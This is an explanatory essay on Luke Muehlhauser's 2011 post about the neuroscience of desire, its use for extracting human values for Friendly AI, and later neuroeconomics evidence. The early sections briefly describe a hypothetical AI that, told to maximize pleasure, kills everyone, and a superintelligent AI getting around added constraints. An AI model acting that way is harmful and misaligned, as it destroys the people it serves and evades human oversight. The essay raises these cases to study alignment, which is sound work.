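# Luke Muehlhauser's "The Neuroscience of Desire" and the extraction of human values for Friendly AI

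## The 2011 post and the problem it was written for

*The Neuroscience of Desire* is an essay by Luke Muehlhauser on how brains assign value to options and choose among them. He published it on 9 April 2011, under the name lukeprog, on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality. It was the second of a pair, after *The Neuroscience of Pleasure* on 27 March. Most of the essay summarizes findings from neuroeconomics, which uses economic models to study how brains make these choices, and self-help advice follows. In the last sentence, Muehlhauser promises later posts on Friendly AI and on metaethics, the study of what words such as "good" and "right" mean and whether moral facts exist.

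Muehlhauser, who was not a neuroscientist, had studied psychology at university but held no degree (Danaylov, 2012, *Luke Muehlhauser*). He taught himself one field at a time and interviewed philosophers and scientists on his podcast. In 2011 he became a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small organization in the San Francisco Bay Area concerned with the safety of smarter-than-human AI. The institute hired him as a research fellow on 1 September, and by January 2012 he was its executive director. It later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

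### Why a Friendly AI researcher would read about the brain

Friendly AI is the older name for a very powerful AI built so that its goals are good for humans. In an interview that MIRI published after hiring him, Muehlhauser said that his main research problem was what those goals should be. His example of getting them wrong was an AI told to maximize pleasure. It might convert most of Earth's resources into computers, killing everyone, and then run as many small digital minds as possible through the single most pleasurable experience, over and over. That would satisfy the instruction but leave out novelty, exploration and much else that people value. He thought the AI had to want what humans want, because added constraints would not help for long before a vastly more intelligent AI found a way around them.

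Value extraction means finding out what humans want, in a form that an AI could take as its goal. One obvious method is to watch what people do, but Muehlhauser said in an interview that people act in surroundings too complex for their values to be easily inferred from behavior alone. LessWrong's wiki entry *Utility extraction* adds that real choices are often inconsistent, and that methods that assume consistency recover only trivial results. Muehlhauser proposed studying the brain directly. He said that human values are in the brain's neural networks, and that brain imaging and related techniques had begun to show what happens inside it.

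Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had already proposed a way to use such data. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), usually called CEV, he suggested that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. In his simplest illustration, a man named Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A grants his request but doesn't help him, since he would have asked for box B had he known. Extrapolation means working out from a person's present desires what they would want after learning and reflection.

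A harder case in the same essay shows why the AI would need to know what is going on inside a person's head. Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky then imagines looking into Fred's mind and finding that Fred hates Steve and that his talk of protecting others is rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow hatred. An extrapolated Fred who had fulfilled that hope would reject the plan with horror. Neither Fred's words nor his actions would have revealed this, so Yudkowsky wrote that the AI's knowledge of a person "might include a complete readout of your brain-state". He barely specified the procedure for turning that readout into a wish, calling it "something complicated". The "coherent" in the name refers to a further step, in which the AI acts on wishes that many people's extrapolated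 selves share. It needs more agreement to bring about a specific outcome than to prevent one.

Neuroscience therefore bears on CEV's input, the desires people already have. Muehlhauser did not want an AI to adopt those desires straight from a brain scan. He told MIRI that he wanted to eat salty food all day, half wished he didn't, and certainly did not want a machine to feed it to him. But extrapolation has to start from existing desires, and the April post is about how the brain represents them. On the same day, he announced Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value*. LessWrong's *Value Learning* entry credits Dewey with suggesting an AI that considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by its likelihood.

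### Wanting, liking and expected utility

The post continues from *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, in which Muehlhauser divided the brain's reward system into liking (the pleasure of having something), wanting (the drive to get it) and learning (the associations and predictions that tie the two to the world). Each can operate without awareness. Liking and wanting usually go together, which is why people long mistook them for one thing. Rats and humans would electrically stimulate certain areas of their own brains hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and for decades researchers assumed that they enjoyed it. Muehlhauser reported that a careful reading of the transcripts pointed mostly to wanting, sometimes with an unpleasant nervousness in place of pleasure. In a later post, *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, he explained that the two neural pathways are separate but overlap a good deal.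 People therefore tend to enjoy what they wanted and conclude that enjoyment was all they were after, a mistake that designing an AI to maximize pleasure would repeat on a larger scale.

After drawing the distinction, Muehlhauser narrowed his subject to desire "as a cause of decisions under uncertainty", which interested him more than desire as an emotion. From here on the post is about subjective value, meaning how much an option is worth to the chooser, as inferred from choices or brain activity. This differs from wanting in the reward-system sense, since a smoker trying to quit can feel a strong pull toward a cigarette and still choose not to smoke it. Muehlhauser called both "desire" and did not explain how they relate.

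He then sketched a history that begins with expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to a particular person. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Suppose someone whose utility is the square root of the money they receive can take $40 for certain or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. The $40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the person takes the $40, even though the toss pays $50 on average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory, will choose *as if* maximizing expected utility. Economists did not assume that people actually do this calculation.

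Real people break the conditions. Muehlhauser named the best-known case, the Allais paradox, only in a footnote. In its usual form people face two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

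Many people pick A in the first row and B in the second, but no utility function is consistent with both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring A in the first row means that u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). Preferring B in the second row means the reverse inequality.

Psychologists raised further objections to economic models in the 1970s and 1980s. These models assumed that the way an option is described does not affect its value. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred to gamble, an example of a framing effect.

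Behavioral economists responded with models that fit such data better. The most famous is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Many of these models resemble procedures for processing information, and neuroscientists looked for those procedures in the brain. According to Muehlhauser, neuroeconomics began with that search.

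### One value per option

The central claim of *The Neuroscience of Desire* comes from a 2009 review by the neuroscientists Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher. Models of choice from neoclassical economics, behavioral economics and computer science differ, but they share an outline in which a chooser combines the features of each option into a single subjective value and then takes the option with the highest value. Apples and oranges differ in taste, price and shelf life, yet shoppers choose between them easily, so there must be some scale on which the two can be compared. The common currency hypothesis is that the brain really has such a scale.

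Muehlhauser reported that the "as if" might be unnecessary. He cited more than a dozen studies as evidence that two brain areas, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, represent the value of different kinds of goods on a common scale. Dopamine neurons update these values from experience. Other regions, in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, rescale the values to exaggerate the differences between the available options, then choose among them. He thought that changes in a common value signal could also explain aversion to losses and to unknown odds, two of the findings that had conflicted with the standard economic models.

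Muehlhauser noted an unresolved dispute over whether the brain has several valuation systems that can assign inconsistent values to the same action, or whether the systems all feed into one final valuation. He called it too close to call but leaned toward the single valuation, persuaded by Glimcher's 2010 book *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*. The dispute matters a great deal for value extraction because, if there are several inconsistent systems, an AI's designers would have to decide which of them represents the person's values.

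### The advice and the promise

The self-help section advises people to attend to all their desires, because they want more than pleasure. They should regularly take on novel and challenging activities, which keep the dopamine system active and are more satisfying than sleeping or eating. Couples should do such activities together. Low expectations lead to pleasant surprises, because the brain generates a reward signal when an experience turns out better than expected. One reader pointed out that the previous post had recommended looking forward to pleasures, which tends to raise expectations. Muehlhauser suggested looking forward to the fairly certain pleasures and expecting less of complicated plans.

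The fifth point in the list of tips is that many of the neurons involved in valuation and choice fire with some randomness. When two options have nearly equal value, a person will sometimes take the lesser one, even when neither bias nor weak will is involved. Muehlhauser offered this as a reason not to agonize over close decisions, but it also matters for the larger question of extracting human values, because a single choice between near-equals is poor evidence of what the chooser values.

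The post hardly mentions AI, and "Friendly AI" appears only once, in the final sentence. Early on, Muehlhauser joked that he had thought of titling the post "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes: Science Edition!", after an essay by Yudkowsky on the danger of having wishes granted literally. He also listed computer science among the fields with a model of choice. A reader who didn't know his other interests would have taken the post for popular science with practical tips.

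### Groundwork for metaethics and CEV

Two weeks later, on 24 April, he announced a series of posts called "No-Nonsense Metaethics" in *Heading Toward*. He wrote that metaethics had been his target for a while, but "first I had to explain the neuroscience of pleasure and desire". He planned to ban moral words from the discussion and replace them with whatever they stand for, turning philosophical questions into scientific ones. He would then examine the mental processes that make it feel as though some question is still open. He called the resulting position pluralistic moral reductionism, which holds that moral terms can be translated into plain factual ones in more than one useful way, and that arguing over which translation is the true meaning of "right" is a waste of effort. The series was to end with the implications for Friendly AI.

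A skeptical commenter could not see how details about pleasure and desire in the brain would bear on metaethics. Muehlhauser largely agreed, replying that the neuroscience was not crucial but was useful for illustrating what a reduction of moral terms might look like. This was a considerable concession, since he had just presented the neuroscience as a prerequisite. Any stronger case for the brain research would therefore have to rest on its use in extracting human values.

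Muehlhauser made that link explicit on 7 May in *Beginning resources for CEV research*, an annotated reading list. He wrote that he had been working on metaethics and CEV for a couple of months and publishing "mostly prerequisite material", a description that covers the April post. Because CEV extrapolates human motivations, he reasoned, it would help to understand how human motivation works. He put neuroeconomics first among the fields to read, with a pointer to his own bibliography, followed by the neuroscience of emotion and the psychology of motivation. Philosophers had written about extrapolation in terms of what people would want if fully informed, but he judged that work only marginally relevant and thought that "an entirely new literature" was needed. Whether different people's extrapolated motivations would converge was an open question. The science he had summarized thus addressed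 human motivation but not how to extrapolate it, a subject on which he had almost nothing to recommend. He took up both subjects in later posts and in a 2012 paper, which surveyed neuroeconomics as evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify.

### Reception

The post has 73 points, more than anything else published on LessWrong in the preceding five days. The most enthusiastic commenter congratulated Muehlhauser on summarizing the 50 or more most important papers on a facet of human cognition that mattered for Friendly AI, and complained that the community had begun to take such work for granted. Others thanked him for the references. Some found the jargon impenetrable, and he added a warning that the post assumed some microeconomics. Two readers objected to his opening line, which equates achieving one's goals with satisfying one's desires.

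The sharpest criticism was that the post was too short for its material. One reader wrote that it did "little more than list the references", with terse hints about how they fit together, and resembled the obligatory survey section of a research paper. Only someone prepared to read the cited work would get much from it. The complaint is fair because most of the studies appear only as names and dates in footnotes, with no description of the experiments or their subjects, and the post doesn't explain the diagram meant to tie everything together.

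Muehlhauser answered that he had never hoped to teach anyone how the primate brain calculates value, and that people should read a book for that. He only wanted to show that humans seem to be doing "something like maximizing subjective expected utility", a result that he thought had surprised economists too, and that brain research had already explained much of the mechanism. This is still a large claim. If the brain holds a stable value for each option, extracting values is mostly a problem of measurement. But whoever builds the AI must decide what a person's values are while trying to measure them if the resemblance to utility maximization is only loose. The Allais paradox and the framing effects, which Muehlhauser had recounted himself, suggest that it is loose, and his case for anything closer depended on the brain studies in the footnotes.

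## What the brain studies found and how they have held up

Most of the experiments behind the post either recorded from single neurons in monkeys or scanned human brains. Single-neuron recording registers each electrical spike, so it shows which offers make a cell fire faster, but only for a few hundred cells in one or two trained animals. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole human brain, but it measures blood oxygen, which reflects the combined activity of very many neurons slowly and indirectly. Behavior alone doesn't reveal the mechanism behind a choice, because quite different mechanisms can lead to the same one. Neither recordings nor scans can establish that the brain uses a signal to choose, so researchers have to disturb the signal and see whether choices change.

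### A common currency

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) describes a monkey that usually preferred grape juice to apple. Offered one unit of grape or three of apple, it chose each half the time, so grape juice was worth three times as much to it. One group of neurons fired at about the same rate whichever of these it chose, and at the same rate for six units of apple as for two of grape. Their activity tracked the value of the chosen juice, regardless of its type or quantity, where each offer appeared, or how the monkey moved.

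Padoa-Schioppa and Assad then added a third juice and offered the three in pairs. The neurons responded to juice B the same way whether the alternative was the better juice A or the worse juice C. If values stay the same when the alternatives change, preferences will be transitive, meaning that a monkey that prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. Without that stability, there might be no consistent ranking to extract.

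Other recordings, however, suggest that orbitofrontal neurons respond to how an option compares with its alternatives. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, cite a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz in which these neurons responded weakly to an option beside a better one and strongly to the same option beside a worse one. They argue that most later findings also show this dependence. Such a signal shows which option the animal prefers but not how much the option is worth to it, so it adds little to what we can learn by watching the animal choose.

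Human imaging gave the hypothesis its broadest support. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants and looked for places in the brain where the reported peaks clustered. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum, activity mostly rose with subjective value. This held both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for both money and primary rewards such as juice. In other areas, including the anterior insula, some studies reported that activity rose with value and others that it fell. Bartra and colleagues suggested that these areas respond to salience, meaning how much an outcome matters, whether good or bad.

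Activity in the same place for money and juice does not prove that the brain measures both on one scale. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) cites better evidence from two studies that used activity patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to predict values or preferences across categories of goods. But those studies used only rewards, and a bigger reward is also more salient, so the patterns could reflect salience instead of value. The region is also not specific to valuation. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, drew on 466 experiments and found that the region overlaps considerably with the default mode network, which is most active when people have no task to do.

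Scans can also miss value signals. Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis found that many prefrontal neurons encoded the value of the chosen option, but some fired more as that value rose and others fired less. When they averaged across the population, the signal disappeared.

Hayden and Niv argue more broadly that the brain may not compute economic value by default. Anything that influences choice will correlate with a value that researchers infer from choices, so a "value neuron" might instead encode attention, a planned movement or the identity of a particular juice. People can also choose by shortcuts such as the priority heuristic, in which they compare options on the most important feature and move to the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. This reproduces the Allais choices without assigning an overall value to any option.

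Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Such a learner may end up always taking the third action, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four. This behavior is optimal, but nobody could tell from those strengths that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first. An experiment on people by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues fits this account. Participants learned which of two rewarding options was better and which of two punishing options was less bad. Later, given a choice between the poorer rewarding option and the milder punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair. They would not do this if their brains kept one absolute value for each option.

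Hayden and Niv also described evidence that would change their minds. If two offers of 0.1 milliliters of juice, in a combination new to the monkey, produced the same neural response as a single offer of 0.2 milliliters, the signal would add up as amounts of a currency should. They knew of no one who had run this test. The signal should also stay constant when researchers shift a preference by mere exposure, without changing what the good is worth, but activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes when exposure and similar methods alter preferences.

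The most thorough reply is Sripada's *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026). Sripada argues that learning actions directly still requires a measure of total reward, because the learner strengthens whatever led to more of it, and that total has to combine food, safety and everything else. On this view, the brain uses a common currency during learning even if it doesn't use one when choosing. Sripada concedes that people who use a heuristic do not choose directly by value, but argues that they learn which heuristic to use from the rewards each has brought. This is a good answer to the claim that the brain has no common currency, but it helps Muehlhauser less, because a value used during learning may no longer be there to measure when the person chooses.

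Recent recordings in monkeys support both sides. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) had two monkeys choose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. A separate bar on a screen represented each attribute, so the researchers could tell which one the monkey was looking at. Of 322 orbitofrontal neurons, only about 10% at any time combined sweetness and probability into a value for the chosen drink, while 20 to 30% encoded a single attribute. The neurons compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, and the comparison reversed about 200 milliseconds after the monkey's gaze moved to the other drink. Perkins and Rich note, however, that options with no attributes in common may require an overall value, and that the evidence for such values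 is stronger in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Apples and oranges, or money and friendship, share fewer attributes than the two drinks did.

Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, tested a condition of expected utility theory. Given three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst should be exactly as good as the middle one. Two macaques' choices met this condition. Neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe, responded equally to cues that the monkey valued equally, even when one cue signalled a larger reward and the other a more probable one. The result is about as close as anyone has come to finding expected utility in single cells, though it covers only trade-offs between the size and the probability of a reward.

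Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have given conflicting results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) inactivated the inner part of the region in rats, as they had earlier done with the outer part, and the rats went on choosing between goods as before. The procedure had clearly worked, since it disrupted another task in which each reward requires more effort than the last. But when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) inactivated the outer part in mice, in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, the relative value of two juices to the mice fluctuated erratically and their choices became more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak electrical stimulation in monkeys disrupted the comparison of two offers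 without altering the value of either. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) observe that animals do not need the region when they have experienced the values directly, and suggest that it represents the structure of a task and helps predict outcomes.

Muehlhauser's claim has therefore held up in part. Many brain areas contain signals that rise and fall with subjective value, and some of those signals contribute to choice. Researchers have not shown that the brain routinely gives each option one number on a universal scale. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a systematic review from August 2026, still lists as an open question whether choice always requires an integrated value.

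### Learning from surprises

The post's claim about learning rests on Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. A monkey sat in front of a spout, and occasionally a speaker played a tone and then a drop of water came out. At first the neurons fired a burst when the water came. With experience they responded less to the water and more to the tone. If the water came without a tone, the burst returned, and if the tone came without water, firing fell below its normal rate.

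Read Montague and Peter Dayan recognized the pattern from temporal-difference learning, a method by which computers learn from trial and error. It relies on the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

error = reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the learner's estimate of the future reward from its present situation, V(next) is its estimate for the situation that follows, and γ is a discount for delay. If a learner expects 0.6, receives 1 and expects no further reward, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.6 = +0.4. The learner then moves its estimate partway toward the result. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimate is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

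If the water is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the formula gives Schultz's results:

| Event | Calculation | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water without a tone | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Tone, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Water after the tone | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | Little change |
| No water after the tone | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | Drop below normal |

In 2011, the post's best-supported claim was that dopamine neurons encode reward prediction errors. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean had shown that every prediction-error model must satisfy three conditions, and brain activity met them when they and their colleagues tested it. But a prediction error is only a teaching signal. Hayden and Niv point out that it can train action tendencies as easily as it can update the value of each option, so finding it in dopamine neurons doesn't show that the brain stores those values.

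Later work has complicated the theory. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice learn different predictions of the same reward. Some give more weight to good surprises and settle on optimistic predictions, while others give more weight to bad surprises and settle on pessimistic ones. Together they can represent the whole range of likely rewards. This distributional account keeps the prediction error but replaces the single expected value with many. Such neurons could distinguish an option that always pays 5 from one that pays 0 or 10 with equal odds, even though both average 5.

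Other researchers reject or limit the claim that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine release in mice fits a different process, in which the animal looks back from a reward to work out what caused it. In 2025 Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum signals how unexpected an action is, regardless of reward, and reinforces whatever the animal has done repeatedly.

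Kent Berridge, whose work on wanting and liking Muehlhauser had drawn on, has an older rival theory. He holds that dopamine makes cues attractive and so drives wanting, and that wanting can differ from learned value. He and Mike Robinson taught rats that a lever came with a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then induced a craving for salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it, though they had never tasted the solution while craving salt. A value based only on past rewards would still have been negative. So even where the brain stores learned values, those values do not always show what the animal wants now.

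### Noisy choices and crowded menus

Random firing leads a chooser to take the lesser option more often when the values are closer together. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9, and each signal varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 2. The lesser option will then have the stronger signal about 36% of the time. If the values are 10 and 5, this falls to about 4%.

The evidence for Muehlhauser's claim about noise is good. People choose inconsistently even between gambles that the experimenter has fully described, and in recordings from monkeys, chance variations in the firing of value-related neurons often predict variations in choice. But choices also vary for other reasons. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that when two juices were offered one after the other instead of together, monkeys chose much less accurately and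 were biased toward the second offer. An observer cannot tell from behavior alone whether someone who picked differently today made a random slip, attended to something else or now values the options differently.

The rescaling step in Muehlhauser's account may work by divisive normalization, in which the signal for one option is its value divided by a constant plus the summed values of all the options. With a constant of 10, the response R to an option of value V is:

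R = V / (10 + sum of V)

Options worth 20 and 10 produce responses of 20/40 = 0.50 and 10/40 = 0.25. A third option worth 10 raises the divisor to 50, which lowers these responses to 0.40 and 0.20 and the gap between them from 0.25 to 0.20. The better option still produces the larger response, but if the amount of noise stays the same, the irrelevant third option makes people confuse the first two more often.

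Divisive normalization is well established in vision, and researchers have described it in monkeys' parietal cortex and medial orbitofrontal cortex during tasks involving value. Its effect on human choices is far less certain. In 2013 Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported that people choosing among three snacks became worse at picking the better of the top two as the third became more valuable. In 2020 Sebastian Gluth and colleagues found no such effect in two preregistered experiments, one of them a direct replication. More valuable third options did attract people's gaze, so the researchers proposed that value guides attention instead. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's jam study seemed to show a related effect, with 30% of shoppers buying jam after seeing 6 flavors and 3% after seeing 24. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled studies of choosing from many options,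 the average effect was close to zero.

The formula also cannot explain every way extra options alter choices. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. Adding a third candidate much like A roughly halves A's share and leaves B's mostly unchanged. Divisive normalization would shrink the signals for A and B equally, giving neither an advantage. Sripada favors a model in which attention moves from one attribute to another. A and the third candidate split the gains when attention is on personality, while B gets all of them when it is on work ethic.

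### One valuation or several

Researchers commonly distinguish three ways the brain evaluates actions. Goal-directed valuation uses a model of what each action will lead to, so if a regular customer hears that a favorite café has changed hands and now serves terrible coffee, the café loses its appeal at once. Habitual valuation relies on past rewards, so the customer would keep going back until enough bad cups had lowered the café's estimated value. Pavlovian valuation is largely innate and responds to cues such as the smell of fresh pastry, which would draw the customer in whatever the café now sells.

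Muehlhauser gives no argument for a single final valuation beyond his appeal to Glimcher's book, though the idea fits the rest of his account, in which choice circuits receive only one set of values. He also cites Ifat Levy and colleagues, who found in 2010 that the same brain system represents value whether or not people know the odds of a gamble. This is evidence against separate systems for known and unknown odds, but it doesn't show what happens when a habit and a goal conflict.

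Neuroscientists now widely accept that several systems guide action, but they dispute how the brain chooses when those systems favor different actions. Sripada gives an example in which a goal-directed system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a system that has learned actions directly selects B without assigning values. The brain then has no shared scale on which to compare the two systems' outputs. Sripada proposes a second level of valuation, at which the brain estimates how worthwhile it is to follow each system, given its past accuracy, its speed and the effort it takes. The brain would still use a common currency, but it would use it to compare systems rather than options such as coffee and pastries.

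Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found some support for this. People relied more on goal-directed control when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where it improved their results. A simple rule of thinking harder whenever there is more to win would not produce that pattern. Sripada grants that the evidence is not decisive, and the brain might combine the systems in several ways. It could pick a system before any of them reaches an answer, let them all run and then choose among their answers, or act on whichever answer arrives first unless some check overrides it. Behavior in these tasks can show that people switch between systems as if weighing costs and benefits, but not whether any neurons make that comparison.

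## Muehlhauser's case for studying the brain to learn human values

Muehlhauser argued for studying the brain in three more LessWrong posts, published between May and August 2011, and in a 2012 paper. He never set the whole argument out in one place, but it amounts to this:

1. People cannot reliably report what they want.
2. Their behavior does not reliably show it either.
3. The brain processes that produce wanting and choosing contain information that reports and behavior leave out, and neuroscientists have begun to read it.

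Anyone who hopes to give an AI human values as its goal should therefore study those processes.

### What people say they want

Muehlhauser made the case against self-reports in *Inferring Our Desires*, posted on 24 May 2011. It opens with an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately on 13% of those trials, and on at most 26% if we include people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. On the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, for example by citing the woman's smile when they had picked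 a solemn face.

A reader suggested that participants might have noticed the swap and kept quiet to avoid embarrassing the experimenter. That is unlikely to explain most of the result, because 84% of the people who had noticed nothing said, when asked, that they would notice such a swap.

Muehlhauser added evidence from patients whose surgeons had disconnected their brain hemispheres. When researchers flashed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere alone, a patient got up and walked away. The left hemisphere, which produces speech, had not received the word, and the patient explained that he wanted a Coke. Muehlhauser also described a 1973 study in which Mark Lepper and colleagues promised some preschool children a certificate for drawing, which they already enjoyed. Later these children spent about half as much of their free play drawing as children who had expected no reward. He explained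 this by self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own desires from their behavior, just as they infer other people's. On this theory, a child who has drawn for a certificate concludes that she doesn't much like drawing. But another reader proposed that the reward had turned play into work, which people won't do unpaid. In that case the child's desire has really changed, and she isn't mistaken about it.

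The post's evidence for unconscious goals has held up worst. In a 2001 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, people did word-search puzzles, some of which contained words about achievement, such as "strive" and "win". During a second puzzle, a voice on an intercom told everyone to stop. Those who had seen the achievement words were more likely to keep working, and could not say that the words had affected them. Muehlhauser considered such effects "amply confirmed". In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues published *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*. They twice tested a related claim from Bargh's paper, that achievement words improve people's performance, and found no effect among 98 participants in the first test or 66 in the second. They did not repeat the intercom experiment.

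The remaining evidence mostly concerns *why* people want things. *The limits of introspection*, a companion post on LessWrong, quotes the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who concluded that people explain their own mental processes by applying theories about what usually causes what. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people do have direct knowledge of their feelings and judgments, so someone can know that she prefers a face but be wrong about why. The finding that Johansson's group called choice blindness raises doubts about even that knowledge, because people accepted a face they had rejected, though little depended on the choice. In *Preference Change Through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) joke that a choice between cake and death is one of the last safe havens for expected utility theory, since no experimenter could shift that preference.

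A better reason to distrust self-reports came up in the comments. People asked to describe the world they want will leave out most of what matters to them, because it won't occur to them to mention it. The AI in Muehlhauser's example, which is told to maximize pleasure, similarly does harm because of what its instructions omit. Muehlhauser concluded that a world rebuilt from people's accounts of their motives would probably not be what they really wanted. He thought less naive proposals would involve "probing the neuroscience of motivation at the algorithmic level".

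### What people do

Watching behavior avoids the problems of self-report, but habit alone can make behavior a misleading guide to desire. Muehlhauser imagined switching the L and P keys on his computer as a prank on a friend, then typing his own name out of habit and getting "Puke". He knew about the switch and wanted to type "Luke", but an observer who inferred his desires from his keystrokes would have concluded that he wanted to type "Puke".

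He gave a more general argument in *Do Humans Want Things?*, posted on 4 August 2011. It begins with Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which offers a choice between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the options were described by how many people would be saved, 72% of participants chose the certain option, but only 22% of a second group did when the same options were described by how many would die. Muehlhauser wrote that nobody would want an AI to prefer one outcome over another because of the wording.

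Prospect theory attributes such reversals to reference dependence, the valuing of outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of saving *x* lives is √x and the value of losing *x* lives is −√x:

| Description | Reference point | Certain option | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | All 600 die | √200 ≈ 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2 | Certain option |
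| Lives lost | Nobody dies | −√400 = −20 | ⅔ × −√600 ≈ −16.3 | Gamble |

Both rows use the same rule. An AI that learned the rule perfectly still couldn't determine which program to choose until somebody told it which reference point was right.

Muehlhauser argued that reference dependence begins in the sense organs. A friend's blue jeans and green shirt look much the same in a windowless room and in bright sun, though far more light reaches the eye outdoors. (Muehlhauser said a million times more, but hundreds or a few thousand times is more realistic.) The retina averages the light around each point and signals departures from that average, so the absolute intensity is lost before any signal leaves the eye. Hearing, smell and touch adjust in similar ways, and how salty food tastes depends on the sodium already in the body. Glimcher had concluded that the nervous system does not encode the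 objective value of food, drink or anything else animals consume anywhere. Muehlhauser therefore asked in what sense people can want objective states of affairs, such as world peace.

One reader replied that vision was a strange example to choose, because the brain gets it right. A shirt that reflects 40% of the light falling on it sends the eye half as much light as the wall beside it, which reflects 80%, however bright the room is. By discarding the absolute intensity, the brain keeps track of how reflective the shirt is. With framing, by contrast, people's response to the program changes even though the program stays the same. The reader is right, which leaves the sensory part of Muehlhauser's argument weak. People also want many things, such as world peace, that no sense organ measures.

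The problem of changing values remains, and Muehlhauser borrowed a story from Glimcher to illustrate it. An animal that isn't thirsty walks west, finds a lake and dislikes the water. The next day it walks east and finds delicious fruit. If it remembers only how good each trip felt, it will go east when it wakes up thirsty. Real animals can do better, as Robinson and Berridge's salt-craving rats did. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* surveys theories in which animals track both their current and desired internal states. If these theories are right, an animal does want a state of affairs, at least within its own body, and water is worth more to a thirsty animal because the animal is further from that state.

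The August post also seems to contradict the April one, in which Muehlhauser wrote that the brain's valuation areas encode "absolute (and thus transitive) subjective value". In August he wrote that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode value relative to a reference point. He was less sure about the medial prefrontal cortex, though Glimcher had told him that he expected the same there.

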